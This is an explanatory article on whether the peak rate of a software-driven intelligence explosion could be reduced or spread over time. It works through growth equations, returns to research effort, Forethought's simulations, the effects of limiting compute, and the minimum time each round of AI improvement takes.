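# Whether the peak rate of a software-driven intelligence explosion can be spread out or reduced

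## What a software-driven intelligence explosion is, and what its peak rate means

A software-driven intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of AI progress that happens because AI systems take over the work of improving AI software. It needs no additional computer chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe intelligence explosions in general as speed-ups that pack years of advances into months or less. Nobody has yet observed one. In the usual picture, the pace of progress would rise to a maximum, called the peak rate, and then fall as the remaining improvements ran out. Whether anyone could lower the peak rate and spread the same progress over a longer period has become a practical question in AI policy.

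People who want a lower peak mostly worry that things that move at human speed would fall behind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that the world would have to settle very large questions faster than its institutions can deliberate. Others fear that AI safety research would also fall behind. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (Fortune, 2026).

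### From Good's argument to automated research

The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He also claimed that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, according to organism.earth's collection of quotes from the paper. Good had already presented the idea to an IBM audience in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), where he expected the explosion to start once a sufficiently good machine began designing a better one.

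Good's argument leaves out time. It also relies on a step that Good left implicit, as Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, in which the first machine builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on. But a chain of ever better machines need not amount to an explosion. If each machine's gain over its predecessor is half the previous gain, the gains are 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and their total never reaches 2. Each round might also take twice as long as the last. To get an acceleration out of Good's premises, one has to specify how big each improvement is and how long it takes to make, and most of the recent literature is an attempt to estimate both.

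The current argument is about research labour. Chan and colleagues split the loop into two steps. AI systems that are good at research enlarge an AI company's effective workforce, and that workforce then produces better systems, which enlarge it again. The first enlargement could be huge. They estimate that OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). On one set of research tasks, AI systems produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a workforce of 20 million, or between two million and 200 million if we allow for a factor of ten either way. The leading companies now employ thousands of people. The calculation assumes that AI systems match expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's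 systems. Even then, 20 million researchers would not make progress thousands of times as fast, because they would duplicate each other's work and compete for the same chips to run experiments.

The loop is partly closed at the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models wrote over 80% of the company's newly merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Chan and colleagues cite figures showing that the share of research and development work that AI completed there with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction, and that it aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.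 People at both companies still choose what to work on. AI research has not yet reached full automation, the point at which AI systems can do every task in it. Some papers call systems that can do this ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation".

### Software and compute

"Software" here means more than code. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the term for basically everything that improves an AI system apart from hardware: the model's structure, the training method, the data, later fine-tuning, and the tools around the finished model. Compute is the hardware and the calculations it performs. Doubling the chips used for a training run is a gain in compute, while finding a method that reaches the same performance with half the calculations is a gain in software. Forethought estimates that such a halving happens roughly every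 six months for language models.

A software feedback loop can run quickly because it doesn't require manufacturing anything. A company can use a better training method in its next training run. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) compares the delays in improving software and chips. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and improving an existing model takes much less. A new chip design can go into production within weeks, but by the paper's rough estimate, factories then need about a year to produce as many chips as the world already has. Building new factories takes years. So if AI began to improve software and chips at the same time, software would go through several rounds of improvement before the new chips were available in large numbers.

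Compute still matters because researchers test ideas by running experiments, and during a software-driven explosion they have to run them on roughly the chips that exist when it begins.

### Why the rate rises and then falls

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates progress after full automation while keeping the stock of chips fixed. Progress jumps when the automated researchers start work. It then speeds up further only if each round of better software adds more research capacity than the growing difficulty of the next round uses up. The literature calls this balance the returns to research effort, or r. Progress slows as the software nears its "effective limits", where nobody can get much more out of the same chips.

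Progress must eventually slow because computation has physical limits, but the distance to those limits is very uncertain. Davidson and colleagues use an estimate that a human learns with roughly 10²⁴ calculations, and the first AI system to match top human experts might need 10²⁹. That leaves five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) to gain before software learns as efficiently as a brain, and they guess that seven more are possible. Forethought's simulation uses a range of six to 16 orders of magnitude, but much of this is guesswork, according to the paper. Progress could also stall sooner because, as Ord mentions, even the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible algorithm, and the available training data may lack what some skills require.

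Progress peaks when growing difficulty starts to outweigh growing research capacity, which happens before software reaches its limits. If difficulty outweighs capacity from the beginning, progress is fastest right after automation. Ord sketches a third shape, in which the peak lasts for a stretch of time. Once a round of the loop cannot get any shorter, growth may hold at a constant and very high percentage rate until the limits slow it. The software peak also does not have to be the last. Davidson and colleagues describe a "bumpy" scenario in which a rapid software rise ends after about three orders of magnitude, and better and more numerous chips later drive further rises, which begin slowly.

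### Years of progress per year

The usual unit for the rate is years of progress per calendar year. One year of progress is the amount AI advanced in a typical recent year, so the recent rate is 1, and a rate of 10 means ten such years of progress in one calendar year. Forethought's simulation measures progress in effective compute, which combines the hardware behind AI development with the efficiency of the software running on it. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a tenfold gain is one year of progress, a thousandfold gain is three, and the range of six to 16 orders of magnitude is six to 16 years. For scale, three years separated OpenAI's GPT-2, a language model that mostly rambled, from ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from the reasoning model o3.

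At a rate of 10, a year's progress takes about five weeks. At 100, which Davidson and colleagues treat as a theoretical maximum, it takes less than four days, and effective compute doubles about once a day.

An advantage of measuring progress in years is that it doesn't require choosing a numerical scale for intelligence. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress is linear in the ratings players use but exponential in the odds of winning. On either scale, a program as good as the trend would produce in three years is three years ahead. The measure is harder to apply to systems far more capable than any that exist, because it requires extrapolating the trend that far.

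Figures from different papers are also not directly comparable. Forethought assumes that software and compute have each supplied half of recent progress, so fitting three years of progress into one with the chips fixed requires six years' worth of software progress. Chan and colleagues' example of progress becoming ten times as fast refers to software quality alone, which would be a rate of about 5 in Forethought's accounting. The baselines differ too. Forethought measures its initial speed-up against 2020 to 2024, while Chan and colleagues measure theirs against today's pace. Today's pace may well be higher, since Anthropic notes that the length of task AI systems can complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months previously. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to a widely read 2025 scenario, uses a related measure, the "AI R&D progress multiplier",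 whose baseline is the pace human researchers would keep without AI. A figure for how many years of progress fit into one year is an average, so the peak rate within that year is higher unless the pace is perfectly steady.

### Delaying, spreading and capping

Arithmetic ties rate, total and duration together. Adding up the rate over the whole rise gives the total progress, just as adding up speed over a journey gives the distance. If v(t) is the rate at time t and the rise lasts T years, the total is

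P = ∫₀ᵀ v(t) dt

and the average rate is P/T. Since the peak cannot be lower than the average, a rise with a given total and a given peak must last at least P divided by the peak. Twelve years of progress need at least one year if the rate never exceeds 12, and at least four years if it never exceeds 3.

An invented example shows how different interventions affect these quantities. Suppose full automation arrives at the start of 2029, and the rates in that year's four quarters are 4, 12, 24 and 8 years of progress per year. The quarters contribute 1, 3, 6 and 2 years of progress, for a total of 12, and the peak rate is 24.

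| Intervention | Course of the rate | Length of the rise | Peak rate | Total progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 12, 24, 8, for a quarter each, from 2029 | 1 year | 24 | 12 years |
| Delaying the start by two years | 4, 12, 24, 8, for a quarter each, from 2031 | 1 year | 24 | 12 years |
| Spreading the rise | 2, 6, 12, 4, for half a year each, from 2029 | 2 years | 12 | 12 years |
| Capping the total at 4 years | 4, 12, for a quarter each, then a stop | half a year | 12 | 4 years |

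Delaying moves the whole curve to a later date. It leaves the peak unchanged only if nothing else changes in the meantime, and something probably would, because the world keeps making chips. Spreading keeps the total progress the same but stretches it over a longer period. Capping gives up part of the total, and it lowers the peak only if progress stops early enough. A cap at ten years of progress, for example, would leave the peak of 24 unchanged.

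Some proposals don't fit under a single heading. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider, among other measures, limits on how much capabilities may increase within a given period, which is purely spreading. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, has called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. This is a cap with conditions for lifting it. Over 50,000 people had signed the call when the AI Safety Newsletter covered it. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, wants to slow research down so that superintelligence arrives only in 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). This proposal has a target date, as a delay does, but would meet it by slowing progress.

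The peak can sometimes be lowered without making the rise take longer. In the example, a steady rate of 12 would produce the same twelve years of progress in one year with half the peak, but the rate would have to start at three times its original level. A longer rise can also have the same peak. If a government ordered a one-year pause after the second quarter, the rise would last two years and its average rate would fall from 12 to 6, but the rate would still reach 24 after work resumed.

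## Growth models and the quantities that set the peak

The peak rate depends on how fast research capacity grows relative to the difficulty of finding further improvements. Most recent models of an intelligence explosion start from an equation that economists have used for this relationship since the 1990s. Compute is the quantity in the equation that people can most easily control, and the effect of limiting it is simple to calculate.

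### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995. It accounts for an awkward fact about the twentieth century, which is that the number of researchers grew exponentially while economic growth stayed roughly constant. In the notation that Ord uses, it reads

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, here AI software, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ is at most 1. When it is below 1, two hundred people working at once get less than twice as much done as one hundred, because they duplicate work and have to coordinate. Economists call this "stepping on toes". The exponent β is greater than 0 and represents how quickly ideas get harder to find.

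Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g = δ L^λ A^(−β). If the number of researchers stays constant, g falls as software improves. With β = 0.5, for example, each doubling of software cuts the growth rate by about 30%. Growth in the number of human researchers has kept progress going.

After full automation the labour comes from AI systems. Its amount depends on the compute that runs them, C, and on how much research they get done with each unit of compute. If A measures that efficiency, then L = C × A, and the equation becomes

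dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

with a growth rate of g = δ C^λ A^(λ−β). Better software now raises the growth rate through λ, by adding labour, and lowers it through β. The substitution is not new. Ord credits it to Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and later to Hans Moravec, who both applied it to AI systems that speed up the improvement of computer chips.

Treating A as efficiency requires defining efficiency broadly, because new software also makes AI systems more capable. By convention, Forethought counts any improvement as a doubling of software if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would.

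### What r measures

Forethought's paper on whether an explosion would happen at all explains the race with a toy example. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two systems. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two systems need three months to write the six papers, and four systems need four and a half months to write the 18, so progress is slowing. Suppose instead that each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, about 1.1 months and so on, and the total stays under eight months however many doublings there are. If the number of papers exactly doubles each time, every doubling takes two months.

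The returns to research effort, r, put this in one number. They are the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and in terms of the equation

r = λ/β

The toy example has no duplication, so λ is 1. Its r is about 0.6 in the fizzle case and 1.7 in the explosion case. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research.

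Ord also uses the letter r, but for the whole exponent 1+λ−β. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, Forethought's r (λ/β) is 1.4 and Ord's is 1.2. Both exceed 1 exactly when λ > β, so either one shows whether progress accelerates, but their values aren't interchangeable. From here on, r means λ/β.

If r stays above 1, the equation makes software infinitely good on a finite date. Ord is not sure anyone in the field believes this would happen. The usual view is that the equation could describe much of the rise but would stop fitting as software neared some limit.

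Progress can be fast even if r is below 1. Forethought considers a case where the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so all five make software about 30 times better in a little under a year. That is comparable to the recent yearly gain from software and hardware together. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. Both cases ignore duplication, which would bring them closer together.

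### Where the rate peaks

If the exponents are fixed, the growth rate either rises forever or falls from the beginning. It can therefore peak in the middle only if r falls, as r must when software nears its limits.

Each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), which equals 2^(λ(1−1/r)). The growth rate therefore rises while r is above 1, holds steady at r = 1, and falls when r is below 1. It peaks when worsening returns bring r down to 1, regardless of the path r takes. If r is already below 1 at full automation, the initial jump from putting AI systems to work determines the height of the peak.

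### What less compute does

Compute appears in the equation once, as C^λ. Suppose a government or a company holds C to a constant fraction k of what it would otherwise have been. At every level of software, the speed of improvement is then k^λ times what it would have been. Software passes through the same levels, but each stage takes 1/k^λ times as long. The peak rate is k^λ times as high, only because the same total progress is spread over a longer time.

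With λ = 0.7 and a tenth of the compute, k^λ is 0.1^0.7, or about 0.2. An explosion that would have lasted four months and peaked at 10 times the recent pace would then last 20 months and peak at twice the recent pace.

Because λ is below 1, compute has to be cut by more than the intended cut in the peak. In this example, halving the peak requires cutting compute to about 37% of its original level, and lowering the peak to a tenth requires cutting compute to less than 4%. Compute limits reduce the peak even less when λ is lower. If λ were 0.3, cutting compute to a tenth would only halve the peak, to 5, and the explosion would last eight months. If λ were 1, the same cut would make the explosion last 40 months, and progress would never exceed the recent pace.

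The derivation doesn't require a value for r or an estimate of how far away the limits are. Everything on the right-hand side apart from C^λ could be any function of A, and the stretching would work the same way. Someone planning a compute limit could therefore badly misjudge how explosive progress would be and still correctly predict the factor by which the limit slows it, if their estimate of λ was roughly right.

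It also requires the limit to apply throughout the rise, because the rate jumps as soon as C does. Anything that takes a fixed amount of time regardless of compute will not stretch. "Total progress" here means progress in software. If the limit also covers the chips that train the final AI system, cutting them to a tenth leaves that system with a tenth of the effective compute it would otherwise have, a gap of about a year of progress at the recent pace.

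Researchers also need compute for experiments. Forethought's simulation treats research input as a product, (labour)^α × (experiment compute)^(1−α), and raises the whole product to the duplication exponent λ. Its median values are α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6. With these values, cutting all research compute to a tenth slows progress by a factor of four. Making the same cut only to the chips that run AI researchers, or only to the chips for experiments, slows it by a factor of two. The slowdown would be smaller still if the company could move chips over from the other use. Forethought acknowledges that the product form is an important assumption, because it lets extra labour make up for missing experiments quite easily.

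A limit that tightens over time could flatten the peak without slowing the early stages. To keep the growth rate constant while r is above 1, compute would have to shrink by a factor of 2^(1−1/r) with each doubling of software. At r = 1.4, that means 18% less compute per doubling. After ten doublings, research would be running at its original pace on about a seventh of the original chips. With all the chips, it would be running four times as fast, assuming λ = 0.7. In its earlier paper, Forethought raises the possibility that people might aim for steady exponential growth deliberately or arrive at it by accident. The accidental version resembles the response to COVID, when many countries tightened restrictions as cases rose and loosened them as cases fell, which kept the virus's reproduction number near 1 for long periods. A deliberate version would need someone to measure the level of software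 often enough to adjust the limit in time.

### Forethought's simulation

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's August 2025 work for Forethought is the most detailed attempt so far to estimate how high an unmanaged peak might be. They assume that an AI company uses its automated researchers at full strength, without pausing for people to understand new systems, check that they are safe or assess legal risk. They also assume a fixed stock of chips, which they call conservative because more chips would drive additional progress.

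Three inputs do most of the work.

- The **initial speed-up** is how much faster software improves once the automated researchers start, compared with 2020 to 2024. The range is 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.
- The **returns to research effort** at that point range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- The **distance to the limits** of software is six to 16 orders of magnitude.

A fourth and less important input, p, measures how much progress an increase in AI labour produces after allowing for duplication and the fixed supply of experiments. In the notation above, p is λα, and its median is 0.3. In this model r also changes slightly, to λα/β, because extra labour adds less progress without extra experiments.

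The simulation starts with a software doubling time of three months, Forethought's estimate of the recent pace in its own units, and divides this by the initial speed-up. An eightfold speed-up gives a first doubling in about 11 days. At each step, software doubles and r drops by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero at the limits. The next doubling then takes 2^(p(1/r−1)) times as long as the last. With r at 1.2 and p at 0.3, the second doubling takes about 3% less time than the first. Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges, then halved the resulting years of software progress to get years of overall progress.

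They conclude that the explosion has roughly a 60% chance of producing three or more years of progress in one year, and roughly a 20% chance of producing ten or more. The chances of producing the same amounts in four months are about 40% and 10%. They roughly estimate that AI 2027's median forecast amounts to six years of progress in eight months, and their own model gives about a 20% chance of faster progress than that.

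Three years of progress in four months is an average rate of 9 years of progress per year, and ten years in four months is an average of 30. Peak rates are higher than these averages, so on Forethought's inputs the peak is at least 9 in about 40% of runs and at least 30 in about 10%.

The simulation's rule also shows how strongly the peak depends on r. Because r falls in equal steps, it reaches 1 after a fraction 1−1/r of the distance to the limits, where the r in the fraction is the starting value. Suppose software can double 80 times before reaching the limits, which Forethought counts as about ten years of overall progress, and suppose the initial speed-up and p are at their medians of 8 and 0.3.

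| r at full automation | Share of the distance covered at the peak | Peak compared with the initial rate | Peak in years of progress per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | none | 1 time | 4 |
| 1.2 | 17% | 1.3 times | 5 |
| 1.5 | 33% | 3 times | 12 |
| 2 | 50% | 13 times | about 50 |

At the median r of 1.2, the feedback loop adds very little to the peak, which comes almost entirely from the initial speed-up. At an r of 2, which is well inside Forethought's range, the peak is ten times as high.

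### Which inputs anyone could change

The initial speed-up is the quantity most open to human choice. In the simulation, doubling it doubles the maximum pace and halves the explosion's duration, so halving it would spread the same progress over twice as long. Its size depends partly on how the company uses its chips. Forethought assumes that the company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. In a simple version of the growth model, the extra copies speed up software progress by a factor of 2.8 and the faster thinking by a factor of 5.5, for about 15 in total. The copies contribute less because the model applies its penalty for duplicated work only to them. By the same formula, limiting the company to three copies per researcher would cut the speed-up from 15 to about 8, while limiting the systems to three times human thinking speed would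 cut it to about 5. Requiring human approval at certain steps would also slow progress, by restoring delays that the scenario leaves out.

Other methods give different values for this input. Forethought cites five AI researchers whose direct estimates imply a tenfold speed-up of software, but whose estimates of the separate sources of the gain imply a total of 28. Researchers interviewed for AI 2027 estimated how much slower they would work with a tenth of the compute, and their answers lead to a value of 21. Forethought chose a lower median of 8 because weaker AI systems will probably have made some of the easy improvements before full automation.

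Nobody can set r directly, since it mostly reflects how hard the remaining ideas are to find, but compute growth affects it. Forethought's estimate started at 1.4, a figure for computer vision, and rose to 4 after adjustments for growing capabilities and for improvements made after the main training run. It then fell to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get new scales of hardware on which to find new methods. A final reduction for returns worsening by 2030 brought it to 1.2. If chips kept arriving in large numbers during the explosion, the two reductions for fixed hardware would be too large. Limiting new chips would therefore help keep both r and C down.

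People cannot shorten the distance to the limits, although they can cap progress by stopping before they reach them. A longer distance raises the peak as well as the total, because it lets r stay above 1 for more doublings.

The duplication exponent λ might change without anyone intending it. In its earlier paper, Forethought expects AI systems to get in each other's way less than people do, for instance because they can share databases but people can't share memories. That would raise λ and make an explosion stronger. It would also make compute limits more effective at lowering the peak, which scales with k^λ.

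### Retraining and gradual automation

Davidson and Houlden also ran two variants, both meant to be more realistic than the basic model. Their probabilities are as follows.

| Version of the model | 3+ years of progress in one year | 3+ years in four months | 10+ years in one year | 10+ years in four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 56% | 41% | 17% | 12% |
| With retraining | 57% | 41% | 19% | 14% |
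| With gradual automation | 59% | 48% | 32% | 24% |

The retraining variant deals with the time it takes to train each new AI system. As research speeds up, training runs would hold it back unless they got shorter too, so the company has to spend some of its software gains on making them shorter. Forethought assumes that training time must halve whenever the pace of progress doubles. If the pace would otherwise have doubled after every five doublings of software, it now takes six. This lowers the peak somewhat: ten doublings of software that would have quadrupled the pace now raise it only 3.2 times. The probabilities barely move, and three of the four even rise slightly. A likely reason is that the pace also falls more slowly after the peak, because the company can let training runs get longer again. (A fixed minimum length for each round of improvement would limit the peak much more severely,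 and the variant has no such minimum.)

In the gradual variant, AI begins by adding 10% to the pace of software progress, and the boost grows to its full value over five years as compute grows. The chance of ten years of progress in one year is nearly double that in the basic version, but this seems to be because the inputs also changed. Since the gradual version starts earlier, when more improvements are left, Forethought raised the median r from 1.2 to 1.7 and the median distance to the limits from 11 to 14 orders of magnitude. Both changes raise the peak. Davidson has said that with the inputs unchanged, the gradual version gives a slower rise than the basic one. The table is therefore poor evidence that gradual automation would raise the peak.

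### How much weight the models can bear

Some readers objected that the simulation's precision makes its guesses look more reliable than they are. One critic asked why the paper estimates that learning algorithms could become 3 to 30 times better than the brain's, rather than 300 or three million times better. The critic argued that a long paper with equations and thousands of random draws looks like strong evidence, and that people who read only the headline numbers will think someone has measured how large an explosion would be.

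Davidson accepted that the range for the limits should be much wider, and he removed the word "exactly" from a description of what the paper estimates. He did not accept that the model was too elaborate. He replied that the code is very short and that most of the paper's length goes into examining a few inputs from several angles. Writing the model down also lets other people see what follows from the assumptions and put in their own. The paper calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warns that "the exact numbers here are obviously not to be trusted".

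During this exchange, Davidson tested the effect of raising the upper estimate of how far software could improve beyond human learning from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, while the chance of ten years in one year rose by about ten percentage points. The critic's complaint therefore applies mainly to the extreme outcomes. The chance of a moderately high peak depends more on the initial speed-up and on r, for which there is at least some evidence, although the evidence on the initial speed-up is largely a few researchers' guesses.

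Ord objects to the assumption that the rate depends on a fixed power of A, which modellers use to go from returns measured over a few years to a forecast about much better software. Without it, returns above 1 over some stretch are evidence for an explosion but cannot confirm one, because the returns might change later. Behaviour near the threshold is also extremely sensitive to small differences, and measurements of AI progress are rough. Forethought's rule that r falls by an equal amount with each doubling is likewise an assumption about how returns will change. Forethought says returns might worsen far sooner, which would make the peak much lower, or hold up until software is within an order of magnitude of its limits, which would make it much higher.

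Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could hold back an explosion: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that simply take time. The basic equation fully captures only diminishing returns, through λ and β.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, takes up the hard-to-automate tasks. The standard equation treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Taken literally, it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks that all need doing. Software progress can then help in two ways. It can raise capability, the share of tasks that AI can do, or efficiency, the amount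 of work AI does per unit of compute on those tasks. Each has its own version of r:

r_E = λη/β for efficiency, and r_C = λμ/((1−σ)β) for capability.

Here η is how fast efficiency rises as the technology improves, μ is how fast the share of tasks left to humans shrinks, and σ, between 0 and 1, is how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. The lower of the two returns determines the outcome, so an explosion requires both to be above 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. With inputs based on recent data, an explosion occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations.

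The effect of a compute limit therefore depends on which bottleneck applies. When the tasks left to humans are the bottleneck, research output is close to a ceiling set by the number of human researchers and the number of tasks that remain for them, so removing some of the chips that run AI researchers would barely lower the rate. When efficiency is the bottleneck, output eventually becomes proportional to the work the chips supply, and the k^λ rule applies in full. Efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations, so it seems more likely to be the bottleneck over a long rise. But early in the rise, while people still do a substantial share of the work, a limit on the chips that run AI researchers could slow progress by much less than the simple equation suggests.

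## How the time each round of improvement takes limits the speed

Some steps in improving an AI system take time no matter how many chips and researchers a company has. The growth equation leaves this out because it treats every gain in software as adding to research labour instantly. In practice, a better training method adds no research labour until the company has trained a system with it, tested that system and put it to work. Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time between one AI system and the improved system that does the next round of research. He argues that it largely determines how explosive progress can become.

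### Ord's model of rounds

Ord compares repeated rounds of AI improvement to a microphone that picks up its own speaker. The volume rises in steps, because each louder sound has to travel back to the microphone, though the rise seems smooth to a listener. At a distance of 30 metres, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, so an equation that treats the growth as smooth is accurate enough, but a step in AI development can last months or years.

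Let A_n be the capability of AI after n rounds, and let each round add an amount f(A_n):

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

A remains finite after any number of rounds, however fast f grows. Under the continuous equation dA/dt = A², A becomes infinite in a finite time, but adding A² once per round produces only doubly exponential growth, with the number of digits in A roughly doubling each round.

Ord then places the rounds in time. If round n takes T_n, the first n rounds end at T_1 + T_2 + … + T_n. His theorem is that A grows without bound by a finite date exactly when two conditions hold:

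- the round times add up to a finite sum, and
- the gains add up without limit.

If the round times have no finite sum, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite sum, A stays below some fixed level even after infinitely many rounds. If the round times have a finite sum and the gains do not, A passes every level before the total time of the rounds has elapsed.

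Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. Suppose round n takes 1/n years. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … has no limit, so A never reaches infinity on a finite date, even if every round multiplies it by 2^A. If round n instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly less, the sum is finite, and gains as small as 1/n per round are enough for A to reach infinity after about 101 years. Because that date is so far off, the theorem is a poor guide to how fast progress would be over any particular few years.

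### What a shortest possible round does

Ord uses a simple example from Ray Solomonoff. AI researchers run on the computers they are improving, so each doubling of computer speed halves the time to the next one. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, at which point capability becomes infinite.

Suppose that no round can take less than three months. The first four rounds are unaffected, and after three years and nine months capability is 16 times its original level. It then doubles every three months, or grows 16 times a year. At year four, when capability in the original version reaches infinity, it is only 32 times its starting level in this one, and at year five it is 512 times. Halving the minimum round time squares the yearly growth that capability settles at, so a minimum of a month and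 a half would give growth of 256 times a year.

Growth of 16 times a year is not far above the recent tenfold annual growth in effective compute, but it assumes that every three-month round doubles capability. If the four rounds instead multiplied capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256, the total for the year would be about 33,000. Measured in effective compute, progress in the last quarter would run at nearly 10 years of progress per year. A minimum time per round prevents capability from becoming infinite by a finite date, but it sets no upper limit on the rate of progress.

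Gains can grow like this because a better system gets more research done in the same three months. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models how quickly this can happen when there is a delay between an improvement and the extra research capacity it brings. The model has a reproduction number, similar to the one used for diseases, that equals the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which progress gets harder. For the growth equation in the previous section, this number is λ/β, the same as r. More chips or more research effort make progress accelerate faster, but only up to a limit of ln r divided by the delay.

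If r and the round length stay constant, each round can bring at most r times as many doublings of software as the one before. With three-month rounds and an r of 1.2, the pace of progress therefore takes at least 11 months to double, regardless of how much compute the company has. With an r of 2, it could double every three months.

Ord finds it plausible that each round would instead bring a fixed percentage gain, so his sketch of an explosion includes a period of steady growth. He told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that AI improving AI probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. But he warns in his paper that progress could be dangerously fast without an explosion, for instance if AI made it ten times as fast throughout.

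### What sets the length of a round

AI development contains many feedback loops of very different lengths. Ord's examples range from seconds for redesigning the tools around a model, to months for improving pretraining (the long main phase of training), to decades for developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips. A company could repeat the shortest loop thousands of times a day, but Ord expects its gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

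Training runs are probably the most important of the slow steps, according to Chan and colleagues, and they can take three months or more. The research group Epoch AI found that training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year across 38 leading language models released since 2020. It expects this growth to end around 2027, when runs reach about nine months, because a company that starts a very long run commits itself to methods and chips that soon become outdated.

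The trade-off is easy to write down. Suppose better algorithms and hardware together raise the value of a day's training at a continuous rate g per year. A run of length L that has to finish on a given date then produces effective compute in proportion to

L e^(−gL)

which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and that hardware gets 1.35 times better for its price. This makes g about 1.4 and the best length about 8.6 months, the same as Epoch AI's own central estimate. If algorithms improved eight times as fast, which is Forethought's median for the initial speed-up, the best length would fall to about 40 days.

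This supports an argument that Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make in Forethought's paper on whether an explosion would happen at all. They treat the length of a training run as an economic choice and expect companies to choose much shorter runs when systems go out of date quickly. Better software can make shorter runs possible. In their example, runs take two months and training becomes 30 times more efficient. The company could use a factor of three to cut each run to about 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable system. They conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it, as long as each run can be somewhat shorter than the last.

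Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) gives a rough estimate of the delay from retraining. In its toy model, the first fully automated researcher took 100 days to train, and software initially doubles about once a month. Half the chips then search for better algorithms while the other half continually retrain the AI. In the main example, software reaches infinity after about 16 months, compared with five months if every improvement took effect at once. If the first system took only 30 days to train, software reaches infinity after about ten months. With 100-day runs, getting there in under ten months requires very extreme assumptions. The delay would therefore be longest if full automation came as a surprise, before companies had begun to shorten their runs. Software can still reach infinity in the model because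 it sets no minimum length for a training run.

It also leaves out improvements that need no retraining, such as better prompts and tools, short fine-tuning and more efficient ways of running the model. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single improvement of this kind often helped as much in particular domains as multiplying training compute by more than five, and occasionally as much as multiplying it by about 100. They also suggest that AI researchers might learn to modify parts of an existing model directly, or switch to a kind of AI that doesn't depend on long training. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far such workarounds can go, and that nobody has direct evidence on how much time-intensive steps would slow progress.

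Experiments have a minimum length too. The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of doubling a factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably several times over. In AI, many calculations within an experiment or a training run have to wait for earlier ones. Extra chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but the same experiment finishes sooner only with better technology, such as faster chips. AI researchers could also save some time by running smaller experiments and stopping each one as soon as the result is clear. METR (2026), an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, includes experiments among several bottlenecks that might make an acceleration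 fizzle out, but it doesn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

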